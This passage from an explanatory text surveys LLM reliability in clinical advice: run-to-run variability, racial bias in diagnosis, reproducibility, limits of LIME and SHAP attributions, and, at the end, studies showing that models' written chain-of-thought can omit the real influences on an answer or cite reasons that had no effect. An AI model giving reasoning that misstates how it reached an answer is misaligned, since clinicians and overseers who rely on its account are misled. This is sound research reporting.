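Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make answers repeatable in clinical tests either. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o each of four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures, and asked for exactly three diagnoses each time. A perfectly repeatable model would have named the same three diagnoses for a case in all 250 runs. GPT-4o named between three and six different diagnoses per case at temperature 0, and between 24 and 29 at temperature 1.

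Lowering the temperature made the model more accurate. Its leading diagnosis was right in 89.4% of runs at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. Most of the difference came from one case, an infection of the bile ducts, which the model got right only 70.4% of the time at temperature 1. It recognized carbon monoxide poisoning in every run at every temperature.

Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 may do little to make a model's answers more consistent. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used models to predict from other questionnaires whether a student would score above the cutoff on a depression scale. They ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on each of 400 students. Its answers varied for 16.5% of the students at temperature 0.1 and for 15.5% at temperature 0, a difference that could easily be chance.

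### Five answers about one patient

The 58-year-old with heart failure is a test case from *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025). In the full version, he also has coronary and kidney disease. His haemoglobin had been between 7 and 7.5 since admission until the sixth day, when it fell to 6.9. The researchers asked six AI systems whether he should have a transfusion that day.

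They also asked about three other patients. One had recovered from a bleeding ulcer, and the question was whether to restart her anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) before she went home. Another wanted to leave hospital after pneumonia, but his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen slightly. The last had to stop her anticoagulant for a procedure and might need bridging, which means taking a short-acting anticoagulant in the meantime. The researchers picked these questions because guidelines give limited direction on them and doctors differ. They asked each system each question five times, using a new session each time and the default settings. The table gives each system's more frequent answer and how many of the five runs produced it.

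| System | Transfuse? | Restart anticoagulant? | Discharge? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (5) | No (5) |
| GPT-o1 | Yes (5) | No (3) | No (5) | No (5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No (3) | No (5) | No (4) | No (5) |
| Grok 3 | Yes (3) | No (3) | Yes (4) | Yes (3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | No (5) | No (3) |
| OpenEvidence | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | No (5) |

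Of the 30 answers about the 58-year-old, 20 recommended transfusion and 10 recommended against it. The systems that recommended it relied on the threshold of 7, while the others emphasized his stable condition and the danger of overloading his heart with fluid. Both arguments are reasonable, so a clinician who asked only once would have had no reason to suspect that the next answer might be the opposite.

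The advice changed at least once in 12 of the 24 combinations of system and patient. Landon and colleagues express this as a consistency score, which went as low as 0.6. That is the lowest possible score for a yes-or-no question asked five times, and answering by coin flip would produce it 62.5% of the time.

OpenEvidence gave the same answer all five times for each of the four patients. Five identical answers for one patient are weak evidence of consistency, since a model that favors one answer 88% of the time would give five identical answers about half the time. But it would do so for all four patients only 8% of the time, so OpenEvidence was probably more consistent than that. It also wrote short, confident directives. No system explicitly mentioned that these decisions were uncertain, and a clinician who used only OpenEvidence would not have discovered the uncertainty by asking again.

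### Clear cases and borderline cases

Landon and colleagues tested models that are now old on short, deliberately difficult cases they had written. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the cases of real patients. The 107 cases, mostly bile duct and pancreatic cancers, came from a Korean hospital's tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on treatment. The researchers submitted each case four times to each of four models, which had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, surveillance and further tests.

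On average, 12.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's repeat answers differed from its first, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Some of these changes matter less than others. The researchers classified each plan by its first step, so "surgery" and "chemotherapy, then surgery" counted as different answers even though both lead to an operation.

The instability also affected which model looked best. Judged by the models' first answers, GPT-4o agreed with the tumour board most often (72.9%) and Claude least often (48.6%). When the researchers instead used each model's most frequent answer, Gemini agreed most often (74.5%) and Claude's agreement rose to 66.3%. A hospital that tests each case once could therefore buy a different model from one that tests each case four times.

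In Yang and colleagues' depression study, GPT-5.4-mini was most likely to change its answer when its probability was near the cutoff for a positive result. The main test ran each model ten times on each of 2,258 students. GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent results for 23.6% of the students and Gemini 3 Flash for only 1.5%, though the two models had different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Each model gave a probability, and the software counted 0.5 or more as positive. GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent on all 47 students whose typical probability was within 0.05 of that cutoff, but on only 51 of the 1,497 whose typical probability was at least 0.20 away.

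We would expect this from the softmax example. Small disturbances are much more likely to change the model's answer when two answers are close in probability than when the model strongly favours one. Advice is likely to vary for patients like the 58-year-old, whose haemoglobin of 6.9 is just below a threshold of 7. A doctor would also want a second opinion on such patients.

Newer models are not reliably more consistent. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 models 45 symptom descriptions from real people who had asked for advice online, repeating each description ten times per model. The models had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), ranged from 0.65 for GPT-5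 with reasoning to 0.97 for GPT-4.5, with no clear trend from older to newer models.

GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave less repeatable answers when they reasoned first. Kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.69 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.93 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2. This may be because a longer text has more places where runs can diverge.

Agreement can also be high because a model tells almost everyone to see a doctor. The three models with a kappa above 0.9 never recommended self-care for the 13 people who needed nothing more. By contrast, o4-mini-high had a kappa of only 0.70 but recognized about half of the self-care cases.

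### Asking several times

Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer improves consistency less than one might expect. If the model recommends "transfuse" in 60% of runs and "observe" in 40%, the majority of five runs will still be "observe" 32% of the time. Two clinicians who each ask once about the same patient will get conflicting advice 48% of the time, and if each takes the majority of five runs, this falls only to 43%.

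Majority voting does little for accuracy either. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points in the study by Kopka and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues saw only a tiny improvement from ten runs. Claude's agreement with the tumour board improved, which is more encouraging, but GPT-4o's fell slightly under the same method. Repeated runs may be more useful for identifying uncertain cases, though that concerns confidence rather than repeatability.

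### Changing details that should not matter

So far the input has stayed the same. In practice, two doctors describing one patient will rarely write identical notes, and one of them may mention an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's dog. A model can answer consistently when the input is identical and still change its answer when the notes differ in these ways.

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested this with 50 invented patients. Each profile began with 15 relevant facts, such as the current diagnosis and hours of sleep. The researchers then added up to 50 irrelevant facts, five at a time, including eye color and whether the patient liked chocolate. They asked four models to score each patient's risk of hospitalization, using four differently worded prompts, and ran every combination five times, for 44,000 runs in total.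 For each patient, they measured how far the average score moved from its value without the irrelevant facts.

They report that the first five irrelevant facts caused the largest shift, but some of that shift would have appeared even if no facts had been added. The original score's distance from itself is zero by definition, and any second set of five runs will differ from the first a little by chance.

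Scores that keep moving as facts are added are better evidence, because chance variation alone would not grow with the number of facts. GPT-4o mini's scores drifted further under all four prompts, and Llama 3.3's did under three. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a significant drift under only one, and that result did not meet the study's own stricter threshold. The study's summary reports an effect across all models and prompts, which is more than these results show.

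The models' responses also included a figure for how much each fact had contributed. Some responses listed picking up litter as lowering the risk by 0.1 because it suggested "healthy lifestyle choices", and having a driver's license as raising it by 0.5 because it was a "potential barrier to accessing care". The researchers did not check whether these facts actually changed the scores by those amounts.

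More troubling, a model's diagnosis can change when only the patient's race or ethnicity changes. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 patient descriptions and gave them to ten models. Half described textbook anorexia, which the models almost always diagnosed. The other half were ambiguous. With the clinical text unchanged, the models diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of the ambiguous cases when the patient was White, 62% when the patient was Black and 71% when the patient was Latine.

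A test of repeatability would not have revealed this bias, because the models repeated it along with their diagnoses. McCalla and colleagues ran 192 of the descriptions at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.1, and eight of the models gave the same diagnosis at both settings 97.5% of the time. Half of those descriptions were clear-cut, but even if every disagreement fell among the ambiguous ones, the diagnoses for those still matched about 95% of the time.

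### Do doctors vary less?

Doctors disagree with each other too. In the MYCIN evaluation, outside experts disagreed with many of the specialists' prescriptions. Jo and colleagues cite studies in which several expert teams reviewed the same pancreatic cancers and differed notably on whether surgery was possible and which treatment to give. In their own data, all four models were more likely to differ from the tumour board's decision when the board's members had been less sure of it.

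This makes the disagreement between models in Landon and colleagues' table less alarming, since six doctors might also have disagreed about the transfusion. But it does not justify a single model giving different answers to the same question. The fair comparison for that would be one doctor who sees the same case twice without remembering it. Neither Landon and colleagues nor Jo and colleagues tested doctors this way, so their studies do not show whether LLMs are less consistent than individual doctors.

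Shyr and colleagues argue that the main difference between clinicians and models is that clinicians, who may also reasonably reach different conclusions, can explain their reasoning and put their disagreement in context. This is a little generous to doctors, who often could not justify the rules they followed when Clancey was working on MYCIN. Still, two doctors who disagree about the 58-year-old can question each other and may find that one of them is more worried about his heart. When two runs of a model give different answers, the cause may be random sampling or server load, in which case there is no medical reason for the difference.

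### Reconstructing an answer later

Suppose the 58-year-old comes to harm after a model advised against transfusion, and six months later an investigator wants to know why. Submitting the same note again may produce the opposite advice. To repeat the original run, the investigator would need the exact text of the question, any hidden instructions the company added, the model version, the temperature and the *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. At temperature 0 the seed would not matter, but the batch size still would. Jarrett and colleagues could not set the seed for GPT-4o, even through OpenAI's interface for programmers.

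Researchers may not be able to tell which model gave an answer. Jo and colleagues selected GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but by default OpenAI's software routed each question to either a faster variant called Instant or a slower one called Thinking, and users could not see which one had answered. The consumer versions of all four models also hid the temperature and other settings. Jo and colleagues conclude that nobody can reproduce their outputs exactly, and they call for hospitals to use a fixed model version and retest it periodically.

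Fixing the version works only while the company still offers it. In February 2026, McCalla and colleagues collected answers from two Claude models, using dated names that always referred to the same version. Anthropic had retired both versions by the time the researchers compared temperatures, so they had to leave Claude out of that check. They used one of the Mistral models under a name ending in "latest", which can refer to a different model from one month to the next.

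Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a model has changed if its name stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared runs from April and August 2026 and found that 96.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's labels matched. The remaining 3.2% could reflect an update or the model's ordinary inconsistency, since it also gave conflicting labels within a single round of testing.

The most dependable evidence is therefore a copy of the original question and answer, saved at the time. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can also keep the model file, the software and the settings. It could then repeat the run years later if the software is batch-invariant or the hospital can recreate the batch.

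### Repeatable and still unexplained

A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. When Jarrett and colleagues also ran their cases without the physical examination findings, GPT-4o at temperature 0 did not name the bile duct infection in any of 250 runs. Shyr and colleagues ran 518 exam questions 100 times with each of five prompts and compared GPT-4's consistency with earlier ratings of its accuracy. For four of the prompts, its correct diagnoses were no more repeatable than its wrong ones.

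Repeatability does not explain an answer, but it helps test what the answer depends on. A hospital that runs an open model at temperature 0 with batch-invariant software can predict that the 58-year-old's note will produce "transfuse" again, but it cannot tell from this whether the model is responding to the haemoglobin or to the consultant's order for blood. If the hospital deletes the line about the order and the advice changes, it can attribute the change to the deletion rather than to chance.

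## What do feature-importance scores say about a decision?

Deleting the consultant's order and running the model again is an *ablation*, a test that removes one element to see whether the output changes. It works well if somebody already suspects that line. Often nobody does, so researchers use *feature attribution*, which scores every part of the input for its influence on the output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce *post-hoc explanations*, which are made after the model answers and separately from the process that produced the answer. Both methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, unlike tools that trace its internal features.

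To see what the scores mean, suppose a program recommends a transfusion if a patient has low haemoglobin or symptoms, and this patient has both. Either alone would have produced the recommendation.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain a model's output for one note, the software:

1. makes hundreds of copies of the note, each with a random selection of words removed;
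2. runs the model on every copy;
3. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original;
4. fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from the words that remain.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, write the formula as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it does not. LIME looks for the values of φ that minimise

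Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the model's output for the copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. The score of word i is φᵢ.

The transfusion rule uses two facts instead of words, so there are only four possible copies. The program recommends a transfusion for every copy except the one with neither fact. If all four copies have the same weight, each fact scores 0.5. If the weights are 1 for the copy with both facts, 0.5 for each copy with one fact and 0.25 for the copy with neither, each fact scores 0.33. The rule doesn't determine which weighting is right, and Fan and colleagues describe LIME's weights as a heuristic choice. The formula is also only approximate. With equal weights, it predicts an output of 1.25 for our patient, although the program's output can't exceed 1.

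### SHAP

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the facts about the patient, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output over a background population.

The calculation is like revealing the facts one at a time and recording how the expected output changes. Suppose half the background population has low haemoglobin, half has symptoms, and the two are independent. The program recommends a transfusion for 75% of this population, so the expected output starts at 0.75. Revealing the low haemoglobin raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25, and revealing the symptoms after that adds nothing. In the opposite order, revealing the symptoms adds 0.25 and revealing the haemoglobin adds nothing. Each fact's score is its average gain over the two orders, 0.125.

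For n features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The rule with two facts has four sets to evaluate. Every extra feature doubles the number, so for a note of 1,000 tokens it has 302 digits. Nobody can calculate that, so the software works from a sample. One common version, Kernel SHAP, reuses LIME's regression with a particular weight:

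π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

In this formula, k is the number of features the copy keeps and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. Fan and colleagues explain that the regression then returns the exact Shapley values, provided it covers every copy.

### Where chance comes in

LIME removes words at random and SHAP samples orderings at random, so a second run of either can produce different scores. Suppose SHAP samples ten orderings of the two facts in the transfusion rule. The facts have identical roles, but they get equal scores only if each comes first in exactly five orderings, which happens about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of runs, one fact ranks above the other by chance. Real software takes more samples but also has many more features to rank.

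A hospital can get the same scores every time by fixing the random seed, but a different seed would still have produced different scores.

These errors can be large. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values, using classifiers simple enough to make those values calculable. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

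### The choice of background population

Even exact Shapley values depend on which background population is chosen, a choice that has nothing to do with the patient. The table gives each fact's exact score for our patient under the "or" rule and under a stricter rule that requires both low haemoglobin and symptoms.

| Share of the population with each fact | Low haemoglobin *or* symptoms | Low haemoglobin *and* symptoms |
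|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.095 |

The patient and the "or" rule are the same in all three rows. If each fact is rare, few people in the population get a transfusion, so the two facts share a large difference between this patient and the average. On a ward where 90% of patients have low haemoglobin and 90% have symptoms, each fact scores 0.005, and a reader could easily conclude that neither mattered.

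A reader also can't tell from the scores which rule the program follows. Each fact scores 0.405 under the "and" rule if about 44% of the population has it, and under the "or" rule if 10% does. A clinician might need to know which rule applies, because if somebody recorded the symptoms by mistake, the recommendation still holds under the "or" rule but not under the "and" rule.

### Integrated gradients and attention

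*Integrated gradients* involves no random draws, but it requires access to the model's internals. It starts from a baseline input x⁰, such as one with every number set to zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it adds up how steeply the output F responds to each feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. The baseline replaces SHAP's background population and affects the scores just as much. A smooth version of the "or" rule is F = a + b − ab, where a and b are the two facts. If the baseline patient has neither fact, each fact scores 0.5. If the baseline patient has symptoms but normal haemoglobin, both facts score 0, because the output is already 1 at the baseline.

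Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, since the model produces them anyway. They determine how much information one token takes in from each of the others, but a high weight on "haemoglobin" does not establish that the word was a reason for the recommendation. The model multiplies each weight by a value vector, and if that vector is close to zero, even a large weight adds almost nothing. Later layers can also change the information the token took in, or leave it unused. Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that attention does not necessarily reflect a token's contribution to the output.

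Combining attention with gradients can give better importance scores. Fan and colleagues compared six methods on models that predicted death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) from hospital records. They removed the features each method rated important and measured how far the model's predicted probability fell, then did the same with the features rated unimportant. Integrated gradients and SHAP did better than random scores in all nine combinations of model and task, but LIME did worse in three. Chefer, which weights attention by gradients, did better than integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where the model used attention.

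SHAP was also slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. The models in this study used diagnosis codes and laboratory results, so the results may not apply to free text.

### Explanations that guarantee the answer

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the answer. Under the "or" rule, our patient has two, low haemoglobin alone and symptoms alone. Under the "and" rule, the only sufficient explanation contains both facts. A clinician who saw these lists could tell at once whether the recommendation would still hold if the information about symptoms were wrong. The lists also don't depend on the background population.

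Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use this definition to criticise SHAP. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value.

Their example can be adapted to medicine. Suppose a program recommends a scan if exactly one of three blood tests is abnormal and the patient has not already had a scan. A patient with three normal tests and no earlier scan gets no recommendation. The three normal tests guarantee this result, so the patient's scan history is irrelevant. But if every combination of test results and scan history is equally common in the population, each normal test scores −0.12, while the absence of an earlier scan scores 0.17. Someone who ranked the reasons by the size of their scores would put the scan history first.

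To find out how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant rules that use four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one patient. Each rule covers 16 possible patients, and across all these cases the misranking occurred about 10% of the time. An irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the scan example, in only 0.16% of cases. Their *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading examples exist for any larger number of features, but the proof does not establish how often they occur in models that hospitals use.

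A feature that determines the output can also score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is "yes", the output is 1. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For a patient with two yeses, the first feature guarantees the output of 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Revealing the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The score averages these two changes, so the first feature scores 0, while the second scores 0.25.

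### The case for SHAP

The best reply is that SHAP measures something else, because its scores divide up the difference between this patient and the average patient. In the scan example, the program recommends a scan for 3 of the 16 possible patients, or 19%, but for 38% of those with no earlier scan. Having no earlier scan therefore makes a recommendation more likely than average, and its positive score correctly reflects that.

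SHAP also has useful formal properties. The scores add up to the whole difference, features with the same influence get the same score, and a feature that never affects the model gets 0. Scan history gets a score because it affects the program's advice about other patients. A hospital checking whether a risk model tends to rely on age across thousands of patients may care more about that tendency than about what guarantees each result.

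This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a clinician who takes the scores as reasons for one decision. Why this patient's result differs from the average is a different question from what was enough to produce it, and a clinician can't tell from a bar chart of SHAP scores which question the chart addresses.

The critics still see a use for Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems solely to the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up the existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most, but proposes new ones built on sufficient explanations. For example, v(S) could be 1 if the facts in S guarantee the answer and 0 otherwise. In the scan example, each normal test would then score one third and the scan history 0, whatever the population.

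Even after the correction, this choice of v gives each of the two facts about the transfusion patient a score of 0.5 under both the "or" rule and the "and" rule. A single number per feature can't show which combinations of features are enough, so a clinician would still need the sufficient explanations.

### Settling for a high probability

A full guarantee can require a long list of facts. A relaxed version accepts a set S if the answer stays the same with at least a chosen probability δ, such as 95%:

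P( f(y) = f(x) | y shares the facts in S ) ≥ δ

Here f is the program, x is our patient and y is a randomly chosen patient. This produces shorter explanations, but some are odd. The program in the scan example recommends no scan for 81% of patients. If δ is 80%, the smallest acceptable set is therefore empty, and the explanation contains no facts about the patient. If δ is 90%, the explanation needs all three blood tests.

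The relaxed version is also harder to compute. An extra fact can never break a full guarantee, so software can start with every fact about the patient and try dropping them one at a time. But learning that the patient has had no earlier scan lowers the probability of the same answer from 81% to 62.5%, so under the relaxed version a set can fail the test while a smaller set inside it passes. Checking a set also takes more work, because an exact probability requires counting all the cases that agree, while one exception is enough to disprove a guarantee.

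Sampling can replace the counting. If 1,000 patients chosen at random from those who share the facts in S all get the same answer, probably fewer than 0.3% of such patients are exceptions. This estimate holds only for the population from which the 1,000 came. Like SHAP's scores, it is a probabilistic explanation, but its meaning is easier to state.

Neither version is practical for an LLM. To prove a guarantee, software has to express the whole model as a set of logical constraints and search for an exception. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation even for ordinary classifiers, and an LLM has billions of numbers to include. The guarantee would also have to hold whatever else the note contained, even a sentence telling the model to advise against transfusion. A haemoglobin of 6.9 alone would almost never guarantee the recommendation, so the explanation would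 probably have to include most of the note.

The relaxed version could leave out such strange notes, but somebody would have to decide which notes count as realistic. The search would also remain enormous, because a 1,000-token note has more than 166 million possible sets of just three tokens, and testing each one properly would take many runs of the model.

### An impossibility theorem

Clinicians often want to know how a small change in the patient would affect the model's recommendation, such as whether it would be more likely to recommend a transfusion if the haemoglobin fell from 6.9 to 6.7. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

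Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*, which excludes LIME. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and the model's average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

The proof works because the scores mix the model's behaviour near the patient with its behaviour far away. Suppose two models use only haemoglobin. Both give our patient a transfusion probability of 0.6, and both average 0.5 over the population. By completeness, haemoglobin must score 0.1 in both. But as the haemoglobin drops below 6.9, one model's probability could rise and the other's could fall, so we can't use the score to tell the two models apart.

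Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, which doctors use for diagnostic tests. Someone who ignored the scores and declared 30% of models "rising" at random would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which add up to 100%. According to the theorem, no test based only on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the background population includes values outside the small range in question.
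- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks usually are. A purely linear model is not, and for such a model the scores give the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features that take a limited number of values, as long as there are more than a few. The theorem therefore does not cover the yes-or-no facts in the transfusion rule. It also concerns the worst case among all models of a given type, so it does not prove that the scores are wrong for any particular trained model.

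Experiments still suggest that the problem is real. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard tables of data and on images, then tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

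They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. A hospital that wants to know what the model does at 6.7 can change the number in the note and run it again. This takes more effort than reading a chart of importance scores, but the result bears directly on the question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Its partial remedy is to score groups of features together. That seems sensible for clinical text, where no single word carries the meaning of "no chest pain".

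### LIME on discharge summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tried LIME on real hospital text. They trained a classifier on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a stay had been longer than the median. The classifier produced a probability but didn't write any text.

The first test removed the ten words with the highest LIME scores, one at a time, from each of 20 summaries. The model's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two words and hardly changed after the first three or four. Removing random words had a weaker and more gradual effect. LIME had therefore found words that affected the model's confidence, but a clinician who read all ten would have overestimated the importance of most of them.

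Many of the high-scoring words, including underscores, numbers, "and" and "Your", also had no obvious medical meaning. After the researchers filtered these out, the list contained more promising words, such as "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera). Filtering made the explanation more plausible but not more faithful, because the model may have been responding to the underscores. The filter also removed "no", which can reverse the meaning of a finding.

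For the last test, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain, and LIME made 500 damaged copies of it. The model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%). One of these copies had lost most of its grammar and much of its content, leaving fragments such as "presented with pain" and "for nitroglycerin", but the model still gave it a probability of 0.778.

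The 86 copies all came from one invented note, about a complaint quite different from the kidney stones in the training data, so the percentage may not apply to ordinary summaries. A confident prediction from fragments isn't necessarily a mistake either, because some of the fragments still suggested a serious illness. The more general problem is that LIME bases its scores on the model's behaviour with broken text. Those scores may be a poor guide to how the model treats the complete sentences that clinicians write. (SHAP can have a similar problem with tables of data, where mixing one patient's facts with another's can produce a pregnant man.)

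Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME's scores can change from run to run, which follows from its random sampling, but they did not measure by how much.

### When the output is a paragraph

The classifier in that study produced one number per summary. An LLM makes a new prediction for every token of its recommendation, based on all the text so far. For a 1,000-token note and a 300-token answer, a complete set of scores would contain 344,850 numbers.

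The usual shortcut is to score the prompt's direct influence on each word of interest in the answer and add up the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this ignores influence passing through the model's own earlier words. Suppose the model reads a haemoglobin of "6.9", writes "severe anaemia" and later writes "transfuse". If "transfuse" depends mostly on "severe anaemia", the direct score of "6.9" will be low, even though "6.9" led the model to write "severe anaemia".

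Walker and Ewetz's solution, CAGE, connects all the tokens in the text in an attribution graph, unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, which link features inside the model. For each generated token, the direct influences of all earlier tokens add up to 1. The method multiplies the influences along each path, then adds the results. If "transfuse" depends 20% on "6.9" directly and 70% on "severe anaemia", which in turn depends 90% on "6.9", the total influence of "6.9" is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.83. In tests on four small Llama and Qwen models, CAGE improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average.

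CAGE sets negative influences to zero because they would make the totals unstable. This is a serious drawback for clinical advice, because the 58-year-old's heart failure is a reason against transfusion and its influence on the advice could disappear from the scores. Walker and Ewetz themselves describe the graph as a structured abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

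Researchers are still working out how to test such scores. A common test keeps or removes each word at random, using its score as the probability, and measures how much the model's output changes. Huang and Chan found that an influential version favoured methods that gave high scores to everything, because these kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores did better than integrated gradients because they kept 80 words on average, compared with 18.

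Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same share of the words. They then compared eight methods and random scores on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using film reviews, yes-or-no questions, questions about stories, and biographies. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. The models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the most important words wrongly, but Huang and Chan could not tell which.

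The study's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average when the test removed the important words, but no method was clearly best when the test kept them. For one of the two models, random scores beat all eight methods at identifying which words to remove from short film reviews. None of the texts were medical, so before showing clinicians highlighted words beside an LLM's recommendation, a hospital would have to check on its own notes that the highlighting was better than random.

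## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Highlighted words are an outside estimate of what influenced a model, but the model can also write its own explanation. Most LLMs write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before or with the answer. For the 58-year-old, the model might write that his haemoglobin of 6.9 is below the threshold of 7, that his weak heart makes extra fluid risky, and that he should therefore get one unit slowly. A clinician can compare each step with the patient's record and the guidelines. The text looks much like MYCIN's printout of its rules.

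An LLM's written reasoning partly resembles MYCIN's explanations, because words the model has already written, such as "severe anaemia", can influence its answer. But MYCIN could only print rules it had tried, whereas an LLM can ignore reasons it has written and leave out ones that affected its answer. Reasons it writes after the answer can't have influenced that answer. For example, one model described carrying the 1 in a sum it had worked out differently.

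In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a chain of thought faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors, though it doesn't have to list every multiplication.

### Two tests

One of the two main ways researchers test this is ablation, which means removing a reason the model gives and checking whether its answer changes. If the model cites the patient's haemoglobin, the tester can remove it from the patient's note to see whether the fact mattered, or from the chain of thought to see whether writing it down mattered.

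In the other test, the tester plants a hint, such as the line about the consultant's order, in a note that didn't contain it. If the advice changes to match, the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Testers use ablation to find stated reasons that had no effect, and planted hints to find influences that the model left out. Both tests work on closed commercial models because testers can edit a patient's note without access to the model's internals.

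Two studies from 2023 suggest that written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the position. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12.

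Later models acknowledge hints more often, but not reliably. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a planted answer about 39% of the time and another in which it mentioned hints 59% of the time. The rate for the same model can evidently vary with the hint.

### Planted hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues applied both tests to three commercial models, which the companies have since replaced. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question, with a right hint in one version and a wrong hint in the other. They asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning and then an answer.

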